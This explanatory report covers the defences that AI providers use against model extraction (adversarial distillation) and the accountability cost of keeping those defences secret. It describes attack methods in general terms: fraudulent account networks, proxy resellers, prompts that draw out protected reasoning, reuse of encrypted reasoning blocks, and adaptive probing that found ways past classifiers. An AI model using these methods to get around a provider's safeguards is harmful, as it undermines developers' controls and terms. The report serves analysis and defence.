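# Secrecy of defences against AI model extraction, and its cost to accountability

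## Model extraction and the defences against it

Model extraction is the copying of an AI model's abilities or inner workings by querying the model and using its answers, without access to its files. It can work against any model offered as a service, because customers can save the answers they receive. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which develop the language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, object to extraction by competitors and have built defences against it, but they publish only part of how those defences work. Secrecy may make a defence harder to defeat, but it leaves customers who are flagged by mistake with little information to contest the decision, and it limits what outsiders can check.

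### Authorised and adversarial distillation

Distillation is an ordinary part of AI development. A developer has a large "teacher" model answer questions and then trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the answers. The student costs less to run and may be small enough to work on a customer's own device. Some of the companies that complain of extraction also sell distillation. Google Cloud offers it, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), but Google's terms of service forbid distilling Gemini without permission.

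The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, distinguished permitted from forbidden distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). In its account, authorised distillation happens inside a company or under an open model's permissive licence, and the developer can often train on the original model's internal probabilities as well as its text. Adversarial distillation is done without the permission of the original model's developer, often through covert or indirect access, and the copier has only the model's outputs to work with. The forum's main worry is that a copy may reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures.

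*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines the term more narrowly, as extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary of the United States or entities that adversary controls. This excludes part of what Google Threat Intelligence Group reports, since Google attributes extraction attempts to private companies and researchers all over the world. A student in Toronto who trains a small model on Gemini's answers without permission is an adversarial distiller if permission is the only test, but not under the CNAS definition.

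### How extraction works

An extractor first needs access to the model. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a laboratory in China has to get access through an intermediary. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes commercial proxy services that resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. The networks spread their traffic across cloud platforms and Anthropic's own API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model), and when Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. CNAS calls such resellers "transfer stations" and describes a mature retail trade, in which the largest seller of Claude access has completed over 50,000 transactions and one relay company lists bans among its operating costs. Many of the buyers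 only want help with code or a translation.

The extractor then uses a program to send large numbers of prompts, chosen to match the abilities it wants. It asks the model to write worked solutions to hard problems, criticise reasoning, grade another model's answers and explain the grades, invent new practice tasks, or remove errors from training data.

The extractor stores the answers alongside the prompts, but need not have written all the prompts itself. Anthropic, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), alleged that some laboratories bought saved conversations from resellers, and that others passed their customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge and kept the replies. In one such case, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI forwarded nearly 300,000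 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days.

The last step is to train the student model. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to imitate the collected answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and is rewarded for good solutions, and the model being copied can grade those solutions. CNAS argues that the gains compound, because a student that has learned from good examples can solve more problems in the next round and so has more to learn from.

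The output extractors prize most is a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out before answering a hard question. These steps show a student model, which is trained on the outputs, a method it may be able to use on other problems, whereas a final answer gives it only a result to imitate. Providers therefore usually withhold the full text, known as protected reasoning, and show a summary or nothing at all. The Frontier Model Forum calls attempts to draw out this material among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. Anthropic also argues, from its own research, that a student trained on a frontier model's outputs can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about either subject.

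### The disclosures of February 2026

Three companies made their complaints public within two weeks. On 12 February Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, but it did not name any firm.

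OpenAI wrote on the same day to the US House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In the passages The News carried, OpenAI claimed that accounts associated with employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had accessed its models through intermediaries that hid their source. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a further claim, that Chinese companies relied on networks of unauthorised resellers. OpenAI had been trying to block this traffic, and the Taipei Times (2026) read the letter as a sign that these efforts had not eliminated the problem.

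Anthropic followed on 23 February with the most detailed allegations. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The table gives details from Anthropic. "Agentic" tasks are tasks in which a model works through many steps with software tools.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What the prompts sought | Stated grounds for naming the company |
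|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replacements for politically sensitive questions | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure indicators, timing that fitted its public product plans |

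These are companies' claims about events on their own systems. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attributions, but its post contains no logs that an outsider could examine. Anthropic also used the findings in that post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Just Security treats OpenAI's letter as corroboration. The letter supports the general pattern but not Anthropic's numbers, and the accounts may not be wholly independent, since Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories.

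Computer Weekly reports no reply from the three accused firms. The denials on record come from the Chinese embassy in Washington, which was responding to later accusations by the US government. The embassy said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar, and called a White House claim of industrial-scale distillation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Computer Weekly also pointed out that the accusers themselves face many claims that they trained their models on other people's work without consent. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The criticism is a fair objection to the word "theft", but it is irrelevant to whether the campaigns took place.

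The extractors' gain is harder to establish. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges amount to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the fine-tuning set for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in early 2025, contained 6.4 billion tokens. But DeepSeek accounted for about 1 per cent of the exchanges, or 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens at Lambert's rate, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set. CNAS concedes that a direct measurement would require training the same model twice, with and without the extracted data, and that outside analysts have neither the model nor the data.

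The allegations have since grown. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, published a joint advisory. It names six Chinese firms and lists the American models each one targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Two days later Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the total it had reported in February for three companies combined.

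### Four kinds of countermeasure

A countermeasure is anything a provider or government does to detect, hinder or punish model extraction. Companies have disclosed four kinds of countermeasure: detecting extraction, attributing it to an actor, responding to it, and making outputs less useful for training.

Detection relies on signals, meaning features of requests or accounts that count as evidence of extraction. CNAS sorts them by what a prompt asks for, who holds the account, where the request comes from, and how the account behaves over time. Anthropic says it has built classifiers, programs that sort requests automatically, to recognise attempts to elicit reasoning for use as training data. It uses separate tools to look for large numbers of accounts acting together.

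Attribution links a campaign to a particular organisation. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with MiniMax's public plans. A provider can block traffic without knowing who sent it, so attribution matters mostly for action outside the platform, such as public accusations or the sanctions that CNAS recommends. A mistaken attribution damages a named company, not only an anonymous account.

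A provider can respond to a flagged request by blocking it, passing it to a weaker model (a fallback), or banning the account. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba. It had already tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts most often used these routes. Customers with good reasons to send unusual requests in bulk also use them.

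The last kind of countermeasure alters the model's output. Google, for example, summarises Gemini's reasoning before showing it to users. Because everyone gets the summary, Google does not have to identify extractors, but honest users also lose the full text. Google Threat Intelligence Group also mentions real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance", and Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards with the same purpose that would not worsen the service for legitimate customers. Neither company explained how such a defence distinguishes extractors from legitimate users, or whether it needs to.

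All four face adaptive attackers, who change their methods in response to a defence. When Anthropic banned the Alibaba pool, the traffic moved quickly to a second pool of accounts. Another laboratory, according to Anthropic, ran an experiment of over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that had worked. Such probing lets an attacker learn how a defence works from its responses to many requests. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours when Anthropic released a new model, but it was seeking a better product, not responding to a defence. Strong defences can also lead attackers to target a different model. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that the Chinese firm Zhipu gave up on Fable, a more advanced Claude model, after finding it harder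 to breach, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

### Why honest use can look like extraction

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen in extraction campaigns. In it, the user tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights drawn from real data and "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". Any business analyst might write the same prompt, and its text gives no sign of how the answer will be used. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It lists the hallmarks of such campaigns as massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content of the kind most valuable for training a model.

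Honest customers can also produce all of these patterns. A company that runs one template over 50,000 sales records sends a large number of similar queries. A start-up that tests a coding assistant every night sends the kind of task that extractors want. The Frontier Model Forum calls detection a significant technical challenge because every method in its brief also has benign uses.

A legitimate request or account that a provider flags as extraction is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests or accounts that the provider flags:

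false positive rate = legitimate accounts flagged ÷ all legitimate accounts

Even a low false-positive rate can affect many people when nearly all customers are honest. Anthropic's February post does not give one. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping AI products easy to use.

Signs of coordination help providers narrow down which accounts may be extracting a model, but they can have innocent explanations. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic pointed to identical patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised timing across accounts. A firm whose departments hold separate accounts, pay with one card and run scheduled jobs would show similar signs. Intermediaries make extraction harder to identify. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which let software developers reach many companies' models through one connection, can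 send requests under their own credentials, so the provider may not see who the end user is. Transfer stations mix extraction with everyday queries, and CNAS concludes that providers cannot reliably tell the resulting behaviour from normal use.

A provider may correctly identify extraction but wrongly blame the customer whose account was used. Anthropic says that proxy services often use API credentials stolen from legitimate companies. Extraction can then run through a company's account without its knowledge, and banning the account cuts off the company as well as the thief.

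## What providers publish and what they withhold

A customer whom a provider has wrongly banned can argue only from what the provider has made public, and so can a researcher who wants to know how often such bans happen. The public record is uneven, because secrecy about a defence has several layers, and a provider can be open about one and closed about another:

- Existence: whether a defence operates at all. Google discloses that it summarises Gemini's reasoning before users see it. An invisible safeguard, which changes what a user receives without telling the user, can remain secret even at this layer.
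- Rule: the conduct that the provider forbids, such as training a competing model on its outputs.
- Method: how the defence works in general terms, for example that a classifier screens requests in two stages.
- Signals and thresholds: the features that count as evidence of extraction, and how much of each triggers a response. A payment card shared between accounts is a signal. The number of accounts on one card that leads to a ban is a threshold.
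- Evidence: the facts behind one decision or accusation, such as the metadata that Anthropic traced to particular DeepSeek researchers.
- Performance: how often the defence stops extraction and how often it hits honest users, with enough detail about the test to interpret the figures.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all announced that they defend against extraction, and all three publish terms of service. Toner told the Senate that the companies judged the campaigns they reported in February to be breaches of contract, because the aim was to train directly competing models. It is less clear how far providers mean to enforce their terms, so a university laboratory can read them and still not know whether a provider would act against it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation through closed APIs as a long-standing grey area. Its author helped build the research institute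 Ai2's Olmo models, which learned partly from closed models, and he notes that Elon Musk's company xAI turned out to have distilled from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's post of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new defences had sharply reduced extraction from Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) focuses on protected reasoning and covers three groups of defences: limits on moving reasoning between accounts and models, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and action against the accounts involved.

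The limits on movement address how these services handle a model's reasoning. A model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning at each step. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI sends this reasoning to the customer's program as an encrypted block, which the program returns with the next request so that OpenAI does not have to store it. Anthropic and Google have also used encrypted reasoning. Extractors tried to recover the hidden text by reusing the blocks outside the conversations that produced them.

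The fullest account of Anthropic's response is *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, from the French technology site KultureGeek. Older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read the reasoning of recent ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning. API accounts opened since 31 August cannot alter certain parts of an earlier conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Some customers had to adapt their software to these changes.

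The classifier looks for direct and indirect attempts to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes it as a two-stage system. Anthropic's earlier *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes such a design for a different purpose. In that design, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. More false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flagged exchange is checked again rather than refused. Anthropic may have built its extraction classifier in the same way, but the press accounts do not confirm this.

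Anthropic also links accounts that appear to work together. KultureGeek's list of the signs of a campaign closely matches the signs Anthropic named in February. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after an operation began. It also caps usage and charges for some blocked requests.

Anthropic is fairly open about its methods and names the categories of signals it uses, but it keeps the thresholds secret. It publishes two performance figures, and both need more explanation.

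The larger claim is a fall of around 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers harvest. In a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic puts the number of extracted reasoning tokens at "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". These are the same result in two forms:

reduction = 1 − (tokens extracted after ÷ tokens extracted before)

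A tenfold fall is a 90 per cent reduction, and a hundredfold fall is a 99 per cent reduction. The measure covers only reasoning, but in its one-line description of the post Anthropic claims a reduction of more than 90 per cent in "the rate of distillation". That claim is broader, because an extractor can still train on final answers, code and grades.

The percentage also doesn't show how much extractors still obtain. If they had previously taken a trillion reasoning tokens, a 99 per cent cut would leave them with 10 billion, more than the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates were in DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set. Anthropic may have cut a much smaller total to almost nothing, but the coverage of its post includes no totals.

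Anthropic made the count itself, on its own platform, and KultureGeek points out that this is not an independent audit. A provider can count only the extraction it recognises, so Anthropic's count falls whether an extractor gives up or switches to a technique that Anthropic fails to notice.

The press accounts do not give the two periods that Anthropic compared, and Anthropic calls the evidence early. One of the restrictions applies only to accounts opened in the six weeks before the post. If the earlier period included the alleged Alibaba campaign of May to July, part of the decline may reflect the end of that unusually large campaign rather than the strength of the new defences.

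The second number is a false positive rate of less than 0.1 per cent, which means the classifier would flag fewer than 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Anthropic needed a set of requests known to be legitimate to calculate this rate, but the press accounts do not give the set's size or explain how Anthropic chose and labelled it. The choice of requests could change the result a great deal. Almost any classifier would do well on everyday questions about recipes and holidays, which look nothing like extraction, but requests from researchers who study how models reason would be a much harder test. If Anthropic's reviewers labelled the requests using the same signals as the classifier, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the measured rate would be too low.

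The error rate is for the classifier's decisions on requests, and no press report gives an equivalent rate for account bans. Anthropic bans accounts partly because of their connections to other accounts, so a low error rate for requests does not guarantee a low one for bans.

Anthropic has published more about comparable defences. It calls the new system "roughly as robust" as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build bioweapons, and its test of an early version of those safeguards is well documented. Anthropic's *Constitutional classifiers* describes 10,000 computer-generated prompts designed to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or get past its restrictions. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks*, which also reports that about 183 outside testers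 spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the system. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reports that refusals of real customer traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. This figure is not directly comparable with a false positive rate, because some of the extra refusals may have been correct. But Anthropic has made public the sample, the baseline and the source of the traffic, and has admitted to "impractically high refusal rates" in some of its tests.

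### OpenAI's attack test and student study

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes its use of model training, classifiers, API limits and investigations of coordinated accounts. *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and its classifiers check both users' inputs and the model's outputs. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, tie each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone alters an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. Older models cannot read the new models' reasoning. These limits closely resemble Anthropic's, so the general method is hardly a secret between the two companies.

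OpenAI tested the defences with automated attackers, AI models that revise their attempts in response to what the defence does. The test was "black-box", meaning that the attackers saw only what the system returned and had no view of its inner workings. OpenAI pooled the results of six attacking models and measured two kinds of attack:

| Reasoning the attack tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
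|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

An adaptive test is more informative than a fixed list of known attacks because real extractors also change their methods. OpenAI also usefully measured both kinds of attack, and reported an improvement of about 270-fold for earlier requests but only about 25-fold for current ones. Headlines used the more flattering 270-fold figure.

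However, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the safeguards, because GPT-6.2 Astra is also a different model. Testing it without the updated safeguards would help to separate the two effects. OpenAI is also applying some of the safeguard improvements to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Spanish newspaper OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), so repeating the test on that model would help too.

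The press accounts also leave out how many attacks OpenAI ran, how long each attacker could keep trying, and whether a few recovered sentences counted as a success. No report mentions an outside check of the results. An average over six attackers would not show whether one did much better than the rest. This matters because extractors can look for the few techniques that work and then rely on those, as the laboratory behind the 12,000-request experiment did. A success rate of 0.2 per cent is less reassuring if the successes all came from one repeatable technique than if they were scattered accidents.

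Each week, OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts that it connects with unauthorised distillation, but the press reports give no false positive rate. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the pace of enforcement rose significantly over the summer. The rise could mean more extraction, better detection or more mistakes, and the number of accounts doesn't show which.

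The same post describes an experiment on why a model's reasoning deserves protection. OpenAI trained two copies of one pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and software tool use that a customer would normally see. After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests.

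After a further round of training by reinforcement learning, the results were mixed. According to OKDiario, the student with the exact reasoning then led only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tried, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable mentions the remaining advantage but omits the reversal, while IT之家 reports only the first stage's result. OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of skills useful for cyberattacks. The evidence supports a cautious version of that conclusion, because exact reasoning helps a student in some conditions but further training can remove the benefit in others.

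OpenAI has both the models and the data, so this study comes close to the direct measurement that CNAS said outside analysts could not make. But it compares two forms of distillation, and the press accounts mention no student model trained without the teacher's outputs. The study as reported therefore cannot show how much skill a copier gains from ordinary visible answers, which OpenAI continues to sell. The accounts also omit the test scores, the size of the training sets and the number of training runs, so an outsider cannot tell whether the reversal is a firm result or chance.

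### Evidence in particular cases

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, is an unusually detailed account of one campaign. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports the main figures. The activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, an average of fewer than four each. OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July. It attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, but was unsure whether all the operators belonged to a single actor.

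Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI did not say how often the extraction succeeded, which models it targeted, or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Without that last number, readers can conclude less about Moonshot, because a "core cluster" could be most of the 15,000 users or a small fraction of them. OpenAI's admission of doubt is still valuable because it shows how far the accusation goes.

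Google has published less. Its fullest public account appears to be the February threat report, which named no firm and gave no measure of how well Google's defences work. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* and Toner's testimony have since been more specific than Google was. Both include Google among the companies that published evidence of campaigns by Chinese firms.

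Some information about Google's defences has come from outsiders instead. In early July, independent researchers showed that they could recover protected reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the three companies acknowledged the report. This shows that all three had a weakness and closed that route, but it doesn't provide a general success rate for any company's defences.

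The table summarises each company's public position. "None reported" means that neither the company statements nor the press accounts discussed above contain the information.

| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public | Public | Public |
| Rule | Terms of service and regional limits | Terms of service | Terms of service |
| Method | Limits on moving reasoning, two-stage classifier, account action | Model training, classifiers, API limits, investigations | Summaries of reasoning; other defences in outline only |
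| Signals and thresholds | Signals by category; no thresholds reported | An extraction pattern and account links; no thresholds reported | Little beyond the aim of the prompts |
| Evidence | Named firms, counts, types of metadata; no logs | Counts and a partial attribution; no success rate for the campaign | One campaign's size; no named firm |
| Performance | 90–99% fall in extracted reasoning; false positives below 0.1% | Attack success before and after; no false positive rate reported | None reported |

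### Motives for withholding

Providers seldom explain why they withhold details, so outsiders have to infer most of their motives. The most obvious is fear of evasion. If a provider announced the hourly number of requests above which it suspends an account, an extractor would stay just below that number. This is a good reason to withhold thresholds, the exact form of signals, and any weakness that the provider has not yet fixed. Once a weakness is fixed, there is less reason to keep it secret. OpenAI described the July campaign two months after stopping it, but did not publicly describe its October fix for a later flaw, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports.

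Providers cannot justify withholding the size of a test sample, or how reviewers labelled it, by the fear that extractors will evade their defences, because those facts would barely help an extractor. Detailed results are a harder case. If OpenAI published the success rate of each attack technique, other developers could learn from the figures, but extractors would learn which techniques work best.

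Trade secrecy protects some of the same material for a different reason. A provider spends money on a classifier's code and training data, and a competitor could reuse both, so the provider has a reason to hide the inner details of the method and the signals. This is a weaker reason to hide the general design, since Anthropic has already explained its two-stage system for other risks and disclosed that an earlier version raised computing costs by 50 per cent. The model's reasoning is also commercially valuable, so a provider has a reason to hide it from customers, but telling them that it is hidden does not reduce its value.

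User privacy is mainly a reason to withhold evidence. If Anthropic published the metadata behind its accusations, it would expose individual researchers and staff, some of whom it may have identified wrongly. It could also expose bystanders who had used the same proxy services. But privacy doesn't justify refusing account holders their own records or withholding an overall error rate, which identifies nobody. Privacy also hasn't stopped Anthropic from describing individual requests when they supported its case. The Tribune reports that Anthropic's October post mentioned a query about surveillance footage, linked to China's People's Liberation Army, which had reached Claude through Moonshot's service.

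A company might also be cautious about publishing evidence because a firm it wrongly accuses could sue. OpenAI's wording, "individuals associated with Moonshot AI", claims less than an accusation against the company would. Published error rates might help wrongly banned customers bring claims. That would explain why a provider's lawyers prefer silence about how well its defences perform, but that silence protects the provider at the expense of the people its mistakes have harmed.

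AI developers face a further legal difficulty because they are themselves the target of copyright claims. The newsletter essay *Distilling the arguments down* compares the copying alleged in those claims with model extraction, and recalls that the parallel caused a backlash against the AI companies when they complained about DeepSeek in early 2025. If a developer explained in detail how much a copier gains from its outputs, authors and publishers might quote the argument in their own lawsuits. This could discourage precise claims about the rule and the harm, though no provider has given it as a reason.

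Commercial advantage most affects what companies publish about how well their defences perform. The same essay describes investors' worry in 2025 that distillation would prevent any laboratory from keeping its abilities to itself. Disclosing a high rate of successful extraction would revive that worry, and disclosing a high false positive rate could send customers to a competitor. Companies therefore have an incentive to publish improvements and keep quiet about failures. Anthropic has said that it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, but that sacrifice also reflects well on it. OpenAI made a more awkward admission, that attacks on GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time in one test, but it released that figure in the same post as the later figure of 0.2 per cent.

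## When secrecy makes a defence stronger

Of the motives for withholding details, only the fear of evasion is about how well a defence works. The security case for secrecy rests on four premises:

- Attackers adapt to what they know about a defence.
- Publication would teach them more than probing does.
- The secret lasts long enough to matter.
- Outsiders would not have improved the defence if they had been able to study it.

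Publishing a defence does most harm when it reveals a signal that extractors can easily change. There is good evidence that attackers adapt, including the 12,000-request experiment and the switch to new accounts after Anthropic's Alibaba ban, but some changes are much harder to make than others. Rewording a prompt template is easy, so an extractor who learned that a provider looks for particular wording would soon stop using it. An extractor who learned that high volume looks suspicious could spread the requests over more accounts or weeks, but would still have to send them, because a student model needs a great deal of data.

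### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Cryptographers distrust defences that depend on a secret design. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army's cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Under this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret, and the correspondents must be able to change it whenever they like. Many people handle a cipher system and it takes a long time to replace, whereas a new key is easy to make. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker who knows the whole algorithm still has no practical way to guess the key. Publishing the algorithm therefore helps an attacker little, and it lets other cryptographers look for faults before an enemy finds them.

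Some defences against extraction, such as the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic place on reusing encrypted reasoning, come close to this ideal. An extractor who reads about these limits learns that reusing the reasoning elsewhere will fail, but not how to make it succeed. Both companies have announced their limits and probably lost little by doing so.

A behavioural detector looks for patterns in requests and accounts. Its secret consists of its signals, the weight of each, and its thresholds, rather than a small key that the provider can replace. An experienced extractor can guess many of the signals because they reflect what extraction looks like. Signals are also hard to replace. If extractors learn that a shared payment card counts as evidence, the provider's staff must find another signal in the data and test it on honest customers, and the new signal may be weaker. A threshold is easier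 to change but has few useful settings, since a low one flags ordinary businesses and a high one misses extractors.

Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a poor argument for publishing a detector in full. It does show that a secret detector is fragile, because the damage is hard to repair once the secret gets out. A provider can depend less on secrecy by adding randomness. For example, if it closely reviews a random sample of accounts every week, it can publish the method without revealing which accounts it will pick.

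### What publication adds to probing

Swire, a law professor and former chief counselor for privacy in the Clinton administration, set out to explain why experts disagree about disclosure in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). His message announcing the article, *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), contrasts the computer security cliché that there is "no security through obscurity" with the military and intelligence cliché that "loose lips sink ships".

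For Swire, secrecy makes a defence stronger when disclosure would help attackers more than defenders. The camp he calls "open source" assumes that attackers gain little from seeing a system's design, while defenders gain a lot because outsiders find and fix its faults. The "military" camp assumes the opposite. For example, knowing a sentry's route helps an intruder, and few outsiders would respond to its publication by suggesting a better one.

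Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a security blog post, explains that Swire rates the factors in his model as high or low, without numbers. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. If L is high, attacks soon reveal the defence, so secrecy helps only briefly. Swire thought secrecy helped defenders a great deal in surveillance, where a person who does not know about a wiretap learns nothing about it from making another call.

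Detection of extraction can resemble either case. A provider that quietly watches accounts for a month gives extractors little to learn from, whereas one that refuses a request immediately reveals that something about the request triggered the refusal. An extractor can then vary the request and try again, and a network with 20,000 accounts can do this many times. A provider can lower L by delaying its response, but an honest customer then waits just as long to find out that something is wrong.

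Attackers can get past some defences that respond to every request just by probing them. In OpenAI's black-box test, attackers recovered earlier reasoning more than half the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) cites another example, an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking that finds ways past a closed model's restrictions by sending it many queries. Secrecy about the inner workings did not stop the attackers in these cases. Publishing how a defence works would add more to what attackers can learn by probing when the provider combines evidence from many accounts over several weeks, because no single response then shows which piece of evidence mattered.

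Disclosure can also be partial. In *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Farber (2004) forwarded a reply from David Byrden, who objected that supporters of disclosure do not recommend disclosing everything. His point fits the layers of secrecy around extraction defences, where an exact threshold should stay secret but the size of a test sample need not. Swire's later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separated the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one.

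### Strategic classification and the price of opacity

Customers who know a rule can adapt to it too. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled this as a game between two players, the Jury and the Contestant. The Jury, here the provider, chooses a rule *f* for sorting cases into favourable and unfavourable. The Contestant starts with certain features *x*, learns the rule, and may change the features to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). If a favourable result is worth +1 and an unfavourable one −1, the Contestant chooses the *y* that maximises

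*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

The Jury wants the final result to be correct for the Contestant's original features. It moves first, so it must choose a rule that still works after the Contestant has responded to it.

Suppose that accounts that would naturally send more than 600 requests an hour are extractors and all others are honest. Suppose also that no account will cut its rate by more than 200 to avoid a flag. If the provider publishes a limit of 600, an extractor that would have sent 700 slows to 600 and escapes. If the provider publishes a limit of 400, the same extractor would have to cut its rate by 300, so it doesn't slow down and the provider catches it. An honest account at 500 can slow to 400 and avoid a flag. The published limit of 400 separates the two groups perfectly, but honest customers between 400 and 600 have to slow down. A secret limit of 600 would separate them equally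 well without that burden, as long as the extractors did not discover it.

The model assumes that people know the rule and respond in the best way available to them, and that the Jury can predict how much money or effort each response will take. The second assumption is doubtful for extraction. An extractor who can cheaply open more accounts does not need to slow down, so lowering a published per-account limit achieves little. Publishing a rule is safer when it relies on signals that are hard to fake, such as a verified identity.

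Working out the best published rule can also be very hard. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for separable costs, which split into one part that depends on where the Contestant starts and another that depends on where the Contestant ends up. They also proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient method can find even a locally best rule, meaning one that no small change would improve, in every case unless two classes of problem, P and PLS, are the same. Theorists believe they are different.

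Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when people have to guess the rule. They defined the price of opacity as the extra error that results:

price of opacity = error when people respond to a guess − error when they respond to the real rule

In the example, suppose the provider adopts the limit of 400 but keeps it secret. An honest customer at 500 doesn't know to slow down, so the provider flags the account. The provider catches every extractor either way, so secrecy only causes more honest customers to be flagged.

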